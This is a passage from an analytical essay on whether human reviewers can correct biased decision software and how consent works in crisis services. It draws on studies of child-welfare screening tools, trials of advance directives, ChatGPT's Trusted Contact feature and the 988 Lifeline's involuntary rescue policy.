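Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call selective friction, in which the official always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They think this is easier to justify legally but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. The official may follow the prediction despite the flag. They worry most that officials will instead overrule uncertain predictions in an applicant's favour. If officials do this more often to minority applicants, the flag harms the people it was meant to protect.

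There is some evidence that people accept advice selectively in this way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. If software recommends release for 100 Black and 100 White defendants, and judges overrule it for 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the White defendants, the overrides create the entire gap.

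Sargeant and colleagues also cite, as evidence about lenders, research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that was about judges setting bail. In that research, most overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. The finding is still a reason not to assume that an override corrects the software's bias.

The case against withholding a model's advice is weaker in medicine. A loan officer can't predict the future any better than the model can, but a doctor can examine the patient or order another test, so a doctor deciding without the model's advice may have better evidence. Withholding bad advice had mixed effects in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which did not include a warning flag. A hospital choosing between withholding advice and showing it with a warning would need a trial that compared the two directly and reported the results for each group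 of patients.

### When the reviewer's cases look alike

Deferral can also make reviewers less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied rare categories, such as X-rays showing a collapsed lung, rather than demographic groups. About 3% of the training images in their chest X-ray data were in the rare category. When three deferral methods handed over roughly a tenth of all the images, they handed over 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

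They then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. The share of smooth galaxies was 50% for some participants, 90% for others and 10% for the rest. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the share was 50%, 62% when it was 90% and 79% when it was 10%. The same thing happened with the other category, so people did worst on whichever kind they saw most often. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect a more even mix and begin to doubt a long run of identical answers.

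By contrast, people in studies of baggage screening and mammography tended to miss the rare item. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the task, and amateurs sorting galaxies may not behave like radiologists. Still, most methods for training a deferral system assume that the reviewer's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system sends, and this experiment gives reason to doubt that. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven. The experiment did not test for prejudice, including bias by race or sex.

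### The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

The most detailed evidence on whether people can correct biased software comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county to report possible child neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool mainly predicts whether the child will later be removed from home. In the early years, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a score in the highest range.

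For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, including zeros where records existed, so it displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether workers noticed the errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and in about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest the workers were right, since more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except in the top band.

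This is good evidence that people can catch software's errors in real work, at least when they have another source of information. The workers had details from the call, could open the original records, and had done the job before the tool existed. But the errors came from a fault rather than bias. A worker can see that a family has a record even if the tool read it as zero. But if prejudiced neighbours have reported a Black family many times, the worker sees the same reports that raised the score, so the records provide no independent check. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear change in the gap between Black and White children after the tool arrived.

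Cheng and colleagues examined racial bias more directly in 2022 by comparing the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the share of reported children whose families would have been, or were, investigated.

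| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The tool-alone rule would have sent every child rated high-risk to investigation, or 58% of all the children, while the workers investigated about 47% of Black and White children combined. That difference in overall rates could explain some of the difference between the two racial gaps. But the gap was still 11.7 points in the tool's highest band, a much smaller group that included 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children. The workers' choices therefore seem to have been less unequal than the tool's would have been.

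The workers' choices were not clearly more accurate than the tool's. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than the workers who used it. With the corrected data, it was right 2 percentage points less often. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They add that scoring the workers on the tool's target is unfair, because the workers were not trying to predict the same thing.

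Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared decisions on reports from 2010 to 2020, before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, a report about a Black child was 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one about a White child, and 6 points more likely at the same risk score. The tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The researchers assume that, without the tool, the figures for Black and White children would have followed similar trends. Two of the three helped to develop the tool.

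Both findings can be true, because one compares people using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with people working without it. The workers offset some of the tool's bias, and the tool may also have reduced bias in their decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effects among high-risk reports, for which the county made investigation the default. The gap probably narrowed there because the default limited the workers' discretion.

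The tool's target, removal from home, remains a problem in either comparison because officials and courts decide on removals, and their decisions can be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same is true in Allegheny County, the tool has learned partly from biased decisions, much as the care-management algorithm learned from unequal spending. A study that treats removal as the correct outcome could miss this bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly address this by also comparing children with the same estimated potential for maltreatment, and the gap narrowed among them too.

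Critics object to the tool's design choices, which *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners, treats as policy decisions. One of the partners was the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whose *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) quotes the finding that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and leave them no recourse. A worker who overrides a high score helps that family once, but the same record will raise the score again the next time someone calls about them.

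### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in another American county through a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for a random selection of families they could also see a risk score from 1 to 20. They did not have to consult or follow the score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

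Teams using the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and Grimon and Mills found no clear increase in harm to those children. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large as without the tool, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the results for them are especially uncertain. In simulations, teams with the tool did better than the tool alone, partly because they avoided investigating too many Hispanic and low-income families. The trial could not test this comparison directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

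The benefits were greatest in complicated cases, including those where the workers had said they were unsure. This gives some support to Sargeant and colleagues' recommendation to show people a prediction in hard cases. But the software may have been quite confident in the cases where the workers were unsure.

### Physicians, race and sex

The evidence from medicine is more limited. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, with both actors reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4.

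With the advice, the average score rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, leaving the gap almost unchanged. The gap was also the reverse of the one in an earlier study that used the same case, where physicians had treated the Black woman less well. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that this kind of bias does not appear consistently.

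The trial offers mild reassurance that good advice does not make physicians treat patients less equally, though it used only one case and 25 physicians for each patient. It does not show whether physicians can correct biased software, because the advice was not biased. For the first two questions, every physician read the same prepared answer, whichever patient they had seen. To test that, researchers would have to give physicians advice that was worse for one group of patients and see whether they rejected it.

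## Consent as the fallback

The argument's fifth premise is that someone facing a decision about their own body, liberty or privacy can make a valid choice, and that others will respect it. A system that asks the person before anyone acts depends on both claims being true. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have debated these claims for decades, mostly without software in mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the doctrine came to dominate medicine in the twentieth century, replacing the assumption that the doctor knows best. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent essential in research.

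### What makes consent valid

An encyclopedia article on the elements of consent, also titled *Informed Consent*, lists disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting. For automated systems it helps to add that the choice must be specific and that the person can withdraw it. Suppose a crisis service wants to give a texter's address to a mobile crisis team, a group of mental health workers who visit people at home. The texter's consent is valid if it meets six conditions:

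- information: the service has said who will come, and whether the police might come too;
- understanding: the texter could explain this in their own words;
- capacity: the texter is able to weigh this particular choice now;
- freedom: nobody is pressing them, and the counsellor will keep talking to them if they refuse;
- a specific choice: "yes" covers this visit and no other use of the address;
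- the right to withdraw: the texter can still change their mind and cancel the visit.

A signature or a tap on a button is evidence that someone agreed, but it does not show that they understood. The same article cites polls in which most American physicians took informed consent to mean a signed form or a disclosure.

Advice from AI is especially hard for people to understand. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, reports that between 22% and 58% of people in the European Union have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. More technical detail is unlikely to help, because overloaded patients tend to defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how certain the recommendation is and what that means in practice, where the system performs poorly, and what the alternatives are. Patients have understood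 if they can answer questions about these points afterwards. A crisis counsellor could check understanding in the same way by asking the texter what they expect to happen next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* divides capacity into understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice, and some writers add having values to decide by. If someone has taken an overdose and refuses an ambulance, they must understand that an overdose can be dangerous before they feel ill, and appreciate that this applies to them. They must also be able to compare going to hospital with staying at home, and to state a choice. In many Western countries the law presumes that adults have capacity. Capacity can vary from one choice to another, so a person who cannot weigh a hospital admission may still be able to choose whether a counsellor phones their sister or a friend.

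People tend to question capacity only when a patient refuses. The Hartford Institute for Geriatric Nursing's clinical protocol *Healthcare Decision Making* tells professionals to watch for doubtful or fluctuating capacity also in patients who agree. A system that checked capacity only after a refusal would accept consent from a confused patient.

### Notice, opt-outs and other people's decisions

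Several arrangements resemble consent but give the decision to someone else, or let it go ahead without an answer.

| | Who decides | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person | The action does not go ahead |
| Notice | The organisation | The action goes ahead |
| Opt-out | The person, if they object in time | The action goes ahead |
| Parent's permission | The parent | It depends on the parent's answer |
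| Surrogate's decision | Someone acting for a person without capacity | It depends on the surrogate's answer |

An opt-out is like consent for people who know about it and have time to use it, but for everyone else it is closer to notice. A parent's permission may be legally enough to treat a child even if it doesn't show what the child wants.

A surrogate is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard that ethicists call substituted judgement. If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the usual standard is the patient's best interests. People with capacity can also hand a decision to someone they trust, but the Hartford Institute's protocol requires professionals to confirm this explicitly rather than infer it. Software should not, for example, treat the person a patient messages most often as the patient's representative.

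### The argument for asking, and its problems

The most basic reason to ask for consent is that the decision is about the person being asked. If an ambulance comes, they are the one who has to go to hospital, explain it to their employer and perhaps pay the bill. But a crisis can impair their capacity to decide. Interviewed by Frances (2025) in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside describes suicidal thinking as a kind of tunnel vision in which the person looks for any escape from pain, struggles to remember getting through earlier crises, and does not realise that the urge will probably weaken within days or even hours. This is a strong reason to ask people about their wishes before a crisis, but a weaker reason to stop asking during one, because someone in that state may still be able to make smaller choices about who helps them and how.

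The person also has information the system lacks, such as whether they are alone or whether a violent partner reads their messages. The objection to relying on consent is that a refusal may be a symptom. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who says "don't bother my sister" may be expressing that belief.

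Treating every refusal as a symptom would make the question pointless, though, and there is good evidence that people with severe mental illness refuse selectively when they are well. Henderson, Farrelly and colleagues (2017), in *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*, read 221 crisis plans that English patients had written with their clinical teams and an independent facilitator. In 99 of the plans (45%), patients refused some treatment in advance. Many refused a particular drug, and others refused injections or electroconvulsive therapy. Only one patient preferred to take no medication. Ten refused hospital admission, but seven accepted that it might sometimes be necessary or wanted it only as a last resort. No clinician recorded disagreement with any plan, although some may have kept quiet because they knew they could override a refusal later.

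A counsellor can often learn more by asking why someone refused. If the answer is "My sister is in hospital herself", the objection is practical, and the counsellor can suggest someone else. An answer like "She'd be better off without me" is a reason for greater concern.

Asking for consent also usually takes little effort and is reversible, but the question can come too late. Someone who has taken an overdose may lose consciousness before they reply. Like any other handover, a request for consent therefore needs a deadline and a default action if no reply comes.

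Finally, asking may preserve trust, so that the person answers honestly and comes back next time. There is little direct evidence for this. Henderson and colleagues found that patients who had felt more coerced were more likely to put a refusal in their plan, which suggests that people try to protect themselves from services they experience as coercive. One obstacle is that people who are used to accepting cookie notices may tap "allow" without reading the request. A service can reduce this problem by asking rarely and about one act at a time.

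Asking for consent can also damage trust if the answer makes no difference. If a service has already decided to send an ambulance, it should tell the person so instead of asking, because someone who says no and is sent one anyway will reasonably feel deceived.

### Asking at the moment

The simplest design is to ask the user for consent during the crisis. An article in the law enforcement publication Police1 by a writer who has worked as an emergency dispatcher explains why a general chatbot cannot simply call 911. The chatbot's operator often has no reliable address for the user, so it cannot tell which local emergency centre to contact. The dispatcher might have no number to call back. A model that misclassified a song lyric as a suicide note could send the police to someone's home.

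In one proposal, the user creates a safety profile beforehand, with a verified phone number, a home address and emergency contacts, and agrees to share their location if a crisis arises. If the chatbot later recognises signs of serious danger, it offers to connect them to a counsellor or help them contact emergency services. If the user agrees, the responder receives the address, the number and a short summary. In a related proposal, a counsellor always acts as an intermediary between the chatbot and the emergency services, and decides whether to keep talking, involve a mobile crisis team or call 911.

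This would solve the address problem for people who had enrolled. It would also give them a real choice during the crisis, if the prompt kept the options separate. A person may want to talk to a counsellor but be terrified of the police. If a single "yes" covered both, they would probably refuse both. A better prompt would first offer a counsellor, who would ask again before sharing the address with anyone else. A refusal should lead to another offer, such as a crisis line's number, rather than end the conversation.

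Asking for consent at the moment it is needed depends most heavily on the person's capacity, because that is when they are least able to consider the question. The main alternative is to let people decide beforehand.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 7 May, announced a feature that combines advance agreement with help from someone the user has chosen. Together with the company's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it describes the following steps:

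1. An adult user opens the settings and names one other adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. If automated monitoring later detects that the user may be discussing suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin.
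4. Trained reviewers examine the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no transcript or details of the chat.

The user consents at the first step, and this consent meets most of the conditions for validity. The user chooses to enrol, usually at a calmer time, and agrees to one kind of message being sent to one named person. They can remove the contact at any time. The contact also consents, which matters because the role could be distressing, and they can leave at any time.

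In the third step, ChatGPT tells the user what may happen but does not ask permission, and neither of OpenAI's descriptions mentions a button for cancelling the message. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the user has already agreed to the message and asking again would give the final say to someone whose judgement the crisis may have impaired. The warning still lets the user contact the friend first or remove them in the settings. According to the help page, a reviewer reads the conversation for this purpose only after the user has received the warning.

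A user who consents to a message being sent to a friend has not consented to everything the friend may do in response. The sample message on the help page advises a contact who fears for the user's immediate safety to call emergency services, so a user who agreed only to a text message could receive a visit from the police. Because the message has no details, the friend may be unable to tell a passing remark from a plan for tonight, and may well call if frightened and unable to reach the user. OpenAI recommends that users talk to the contact beforehand, and that conversation is a good time to say when the friend should call for help. The company could also let users choose at enrolment whether the message may include one more fact, such as whether they mentioned a plan.

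The one-hour target is reasonable for a friend's check-in but much too slow for an overdose. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone. The feature allows only one contact per account, so there is nobody else to notify if that person is asleep or on a plane.

### Finding the feature

NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. In September 2026, it reported that a feature meant to help them by notifying someone was hard to find. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A producer who opened a new account was not told about it during set-up, and when she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. After the reporter corrected it, ChatGPT explained that users must turn the feature on in the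 settings and that it cannot notify anyone for those who haven't.

OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

When the suggestion comes during a crisis, the user has to choose a contact while in distress, and the contact may not see the invitation until the next day. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People who have had suicidal thoughts seem to agree. In focus groups run by Whiteside and her colleagues, participants wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. However, those participants came from peer support groups, and Lockman expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal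 thoughts to be more reluctant.

Low enrolment would limit the feature more than any weakness in its detection. In the earlier example of a crisis service, 20 people a day were at imminent risk, the classifier flagged 90% of them and reviewers confirmed 85% of those. Suppose that 5% of people had a trusted contact, and that those at imminent risk were as likely to have one as anyone else. On average, only one of the 20 would have a contact, and the system would notify contacts for 0.77 people a day. Perfect detection would raise that average to one. Raising enrolment to 50% with the original detection rates would raise it to between seven and eight.

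Even then, a notification does not necessarily save a life. Lockman told NPR that she would want to see research on the feature's effects before believing that it saves lives.

### Psychiatric advance directives

Researchers have more thoroughly tested an older form of advance agreement, the psychiatric advance directive. In it, a person with capacity writes down what treatment and support they do and do not want in a future crisis.

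*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French randomised trial with 394 adults. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and had been admitted to hospital against their will within the previous year. Half received a psychiatric advance directive to fill in and the offer of help from a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. The other half received their usual care and information about directives.

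| Over 12 months | Directive and peer worker | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Used it in a crisis | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| Had a compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 35.7% | 39.9% |

For every eight people in the directive group, about one fewer was admitted under compulsion, with a plausible range from one in five to one in 25. Total admissions fell much less. All 79 people hospitalised in the usual-care group were admitted under compulsion at least once, compared with 53 of the 70 hospitalised in the directive group. Tinland and colleagues suggest that directives may make people more willing to accept admission voluntarily, which would mean that more patients agreed to the hospital care they received.

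The directives probably don't account for the whole effect. About 25 fewer people in the directive group had a compulsory admission than expected from the usual-care rate, but clinicians followed only 22 directives in a crisis, and those probably didn't all prevent a compulsory admission. Talking to a peer worker may have helped by itself. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, or to patients and clinicians knowing who was in which group.

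British results are less consistent. An early trial of joint crisis plans, which patients write together with their clinicians, reduced compulsory treatment, but the much larger CRIMSON trial found little effect. According to Johnson, Birken and colleagues, in *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention*, patients made plans that were rarely consulted afterwards. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference mainly to the clinicians' commitment. The early trial's facilitator was a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, while CRIMSON used less senior facilitators whom the teams had never met.

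A Swiss programme tried to keep crisis plans in use by having a mental health worker phone each patient every four weeks. Johnson and colleagues report that 28% of its patients had another compulsory admission within two years, compared with 43% of those in standard care, although uneven drop-out makes the result uncertain. Their own 80-person trial in England adapted this approach to test whether it was practical, not whether it worked. Of the 38 people in the intervention group, 25 attended at least three sessions and made some kind of crisis plan, but this took considerable time and persistence.

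These trials suggest that telling people about an option is not enough, since only 7% of the French patients who received information alone completed a directive. Adding a contact in ChatGPT takes far less effort than writing a directive, but a settings page is a weaker prompt than a researcher's explanation. The trials also suggest that someone has to see the plan when the crisis comes. Software could help by showing the counsellor the person's own plan alongside the flag, though none of these trials tested that.

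Even a plan that staff have read may not bind them. In England an advance refusal is legally binding, but clinicians can override it if the patient is under compulsory treatment. Clinicians in the French trial followed 22 of the 29 directives that patients used in a crisis. So the second half of the fifth premise, that others will respect the person's choice, is only partly true even when the choice is in writing.

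### When the person cannot answer

Most people never write an advance directive, and many directives fail to cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes. Doctors then usually turn to relatives, who are not very good at predicting what the patient would choose. Howard and colleagues report that in studies of hypothetical cases, relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a treatment 54% to 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. According to research summarised in *I Wish I Knew*, surrogates do not seem to predict much better when the patient has chosen them in advance or discussed end-of-life care with them.

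This is less of a problem for Trusted Contact, because the contact does not have to predict anything and can phone the user to ask. But it is an argument against any design in which software lets a chosen friend accept or refuse treatment for a patient and treats the friend's answer as the patient's own.

Some ethicists have proposed that software predict the patient's wishes instead. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and using the patient's age, sex, religion and other characteristics to estimate what that patient would want.

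*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working preference predictor based on machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The software was right up to 70.6% of the time, and all three versions predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. This is encouraging, but it covers only one question, and the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, software that predicted "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time without using any information about them.

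Critics also object that a prediction based on people of the same age and religion does not respect the patient as an individual. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own data, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Nobody has yet built and formally tested a full version. The same group answered the main objections in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

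One objection to using a model to predict a patient's wishes is that it might reproduce opinions common in its general training data when the patient held unusual ones. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem for experiments to settle. Another objection is that emails and messages are private, and the patient may never have agreed to their use for this purpose. Earp and colleagues would prefer that people give permission while they still have capacity, and they suggest that hospitals could run the model on their own computers. A third objection is that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media, and they reply that people may do the same in an advance directive. They accept that software could strain family relationships if it displaced relatives, and want it to inform relatives and doctors, not to decide alone.

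Some of the difficulty will remain however good the models become. If the patient dies without regaining capacity, nobody can check the prediction. Researchers can compare predictions with healthy people's answers about imaginary cases, but people may feel differently when they are ill. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that learned this pattern could produce predictions that reflect mistrust of doctors rather than preferences about dying.

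Patients and relatives may also want different things from a predictor. In interviews, relatives mostly wanted to keep the authority to decide, and some would ignore a prediction because they choose what they themselves think is best. Most patients cared more about receiving the treatment they would have chosen.

A prediction of a patient's wishes is evidence about consent but cannot replace it, so using one to avoid asking a patient who can answer would defeat its purpose. Perhaps the best use of the software is to draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, an idea that Earp and colleagues credit to two of their critics. The patient can then correct the draft.

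### Hard cases

Suppose a man named his sister as his trusted contact last year. Tonight he writes about suicide, sees the warning and replies that ChatGPT must not contact her. If he has capacity, his refusal overrides his earlier agreement, because valid consent includes the right to withdraw. If he lacks capacity, last year's choice is probably a better guide, since he made it for this situation. But a chatbot cannot reliably assess capacity, and people change their minds for good reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life care in which most patients' wishes stayed the same, but about 30% changed unpredictably.

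A service could reduce this uncertainty by asking users at enrolment what it should do if they object during a crisis, and asking them to confirm that choice every year. It could also ask the man for his reason and offer to contact someone else. If his sister now lives with a person who has threatened him, the service should not tell her. If he says he wants to spare her the trouble, a reviewer should see that answer before deciding, because it may be a sign of danger.

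For teenagers, the chosen contact may be the wrong person. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that parents who link their ChatGPT accounts to their children's may receive alerts about high-risk chats without seeing full transcripts. Fox News' *ChatGPT may alert police on suicidal teens* reports that in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be reasonable to call the authorities about a young person seriously discussing suicide if the company could not reach the parents. Contacting parents first works for most families, but if a 15-year-old has written that she wants to die because her father hits her, alerting him could lead to another beating. Because he would be easy to reach, Altman's condition for calling the authorities would not be met.

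Her father's permission to monitor the account is not her consent, and in this case it does not protect her. Trusted Contact accepts only adult users, so she cannot use it to name an aunt or a teacher instead. A safer design would let teenagers nominate a second adult. When a conversation mentions harm at home, it would also hold back the automatic alert and urgently send the case to a trained reviewer, who could ask her which adult is safe to tell. Her view should carry more weight as she gets older. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that the wishes of older adolescents with capacity should guide their medical care, as an adult's would. A younger child may need protection she has not asked for, and it should come from someone other than the person she fears.

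An unconscious patient cannot consent. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* explains that doctors act in the patient's best interests when an acute emergency leaves no time to work out the patient's wishes with relatives. When a decision can wait a few days, such as whether to continue life support, there is time to look for a directive, talk to the family and perhaps consult a predictor of the patient's wishes. Someone who has just collapsed after an overdose needs treatment first, and a system that waits for a "yes" by default could let them die. Software that asks for consent should record "no answer" separately from "refused", so that whoever receives the case knows whether the person said no.

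## Acting without consent in an emergency

Someone who has collapsed after an overdose cannot agree to treatment or refuse it. The fifth premise is harder to defend when the person is awake, understands that the counsellor wants to send an ambulance, and says no.

### The emergency exception

Medical ethics has long allowed doctors to treat people without consent in an emergency. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, but he made an exception for an unconscious patient who needs surgery before anyone can ask. The exception usually has three conditions:

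- the danger is serious and near;
- the person lacks the capacity to decide, or there is no time to ask them or anyone who can speak for them;
- the doctor takes the least intrusive step that is likely to work.

A doctor who has no time to ask for consent in an emergency may treat a patient without it, but a refusal the patient has already made still stands. A Jehovah's Witness with capacity can refuse a blood transfusion even while bleeding to death. So if a suicidal person refuses treatment, the emergency exception applies only if they lack the capacity to make that decision.

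There are two main justifications for intervening without consent. One is the claim that a suicidal crisis impairs judgement so often that a counsellor may presume incapacity. The other comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that a bystander may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, since they presumably do not want to fall into the river. Mill's argument justifies stopping a person only long enough to find out what they know and want, so it supports keeping a caller on the phone but gives little support for holding them in hospital for three days.

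### The 988 Lifeline's procedure

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent American crisis centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. Its rules are in the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), which it revised in June 2024, and in a supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*. Together they require the following steps:

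1. Ask. In every conversation, the counsellor asks whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages.
2. Assess. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor explores their desire to die, their intent, their capability and whatever is holding them back. The risk is imminent if the counsellor believes that, without action, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future.
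3. Engage. The counsellor tries to build enough of a relationship for the person to help secure their own safety.
4. Use the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe. This could be a safety plan, a relative who stays with them or a visit from a mobile crisis team.
5. Consult a supervisor. One must be available at all hours, and a colleague of the same rank is not enough.
6. Intervene involuntarily, as a last resort. If a person at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must ask for emergency responders with or without consent.
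7. Review the case. The centre checks that responders reached the person, and a supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The review form asks whether the counsellor tried to get consent and whether the person had a psychiatric advance directive.

Suppose a caller says she is holding a gun and wants to die. Under the guide, the counsellor has to try to reduce the danger first, because that may still be possible even though she has begun to act. The caller might agree to lock the gun in a neighbour's car and stay on the line. If she had already swallowed pills that could kill her, the attempt would be in progress and the sixth step would apply much sooner.

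Unlike the medical exception, the sixth step does not mention capacity. A lucid caller who is "unwilling" gets the same response as a delirious one who is "unable". The step is also mandatory, so a counsellor who respected the lucid caller's refusal would break the policy.

The other protections are weaker than they appear. The policy calls a supervisor's approval before a dispatch ideal but lets each centre decide when counsellors must consult a supervisor. The required review covers only cases in which a counsellor asked for responders, so it would miss any case in which a counsellor wrongly decided not to send help.

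The policy was due for its next review on 27 May 2026, but the Lifeline does not seem to have published a newer version.

### How often it happens

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper published by the Lifeline's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, covers 336,894 calls answered by 38 centres between October 2020 and September 2021, before the line took the number 988. The centres recorded 10,665 callers at imminent risk, 2,705 voluntary rescues and 2,258 involuntary ones. In another 607 cases, they sent responders who could not find the person. About one call in 150 led to a recorded involuntary rescue.

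The 2,258 involuntary rescues equal about a fifth of the 10,665 imminent-risk calls. Drapeau gives that percentage but warns that centres report the two categories separately, so some of the rescues may not be among those calls. The Lifeline's current definition of an involuntary rescue also includes people who are medically unable to agree. If centres counted the same way when these figures were collected, the 2,258 include unconscious people, whom the ordinary emergency exception covers, as well as people who refused. The figures do not separate the two groups, although the ethical argument depends almost entirely on the people who refused.

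A low rate can still affect many people. The line received 15.8 million calls between its relaunch in July 2022 and the spring of 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows and the Mental Health* (2026). If the earlier rate still applied, centres would have made roughly 100,000 involuntary rescues in that time.

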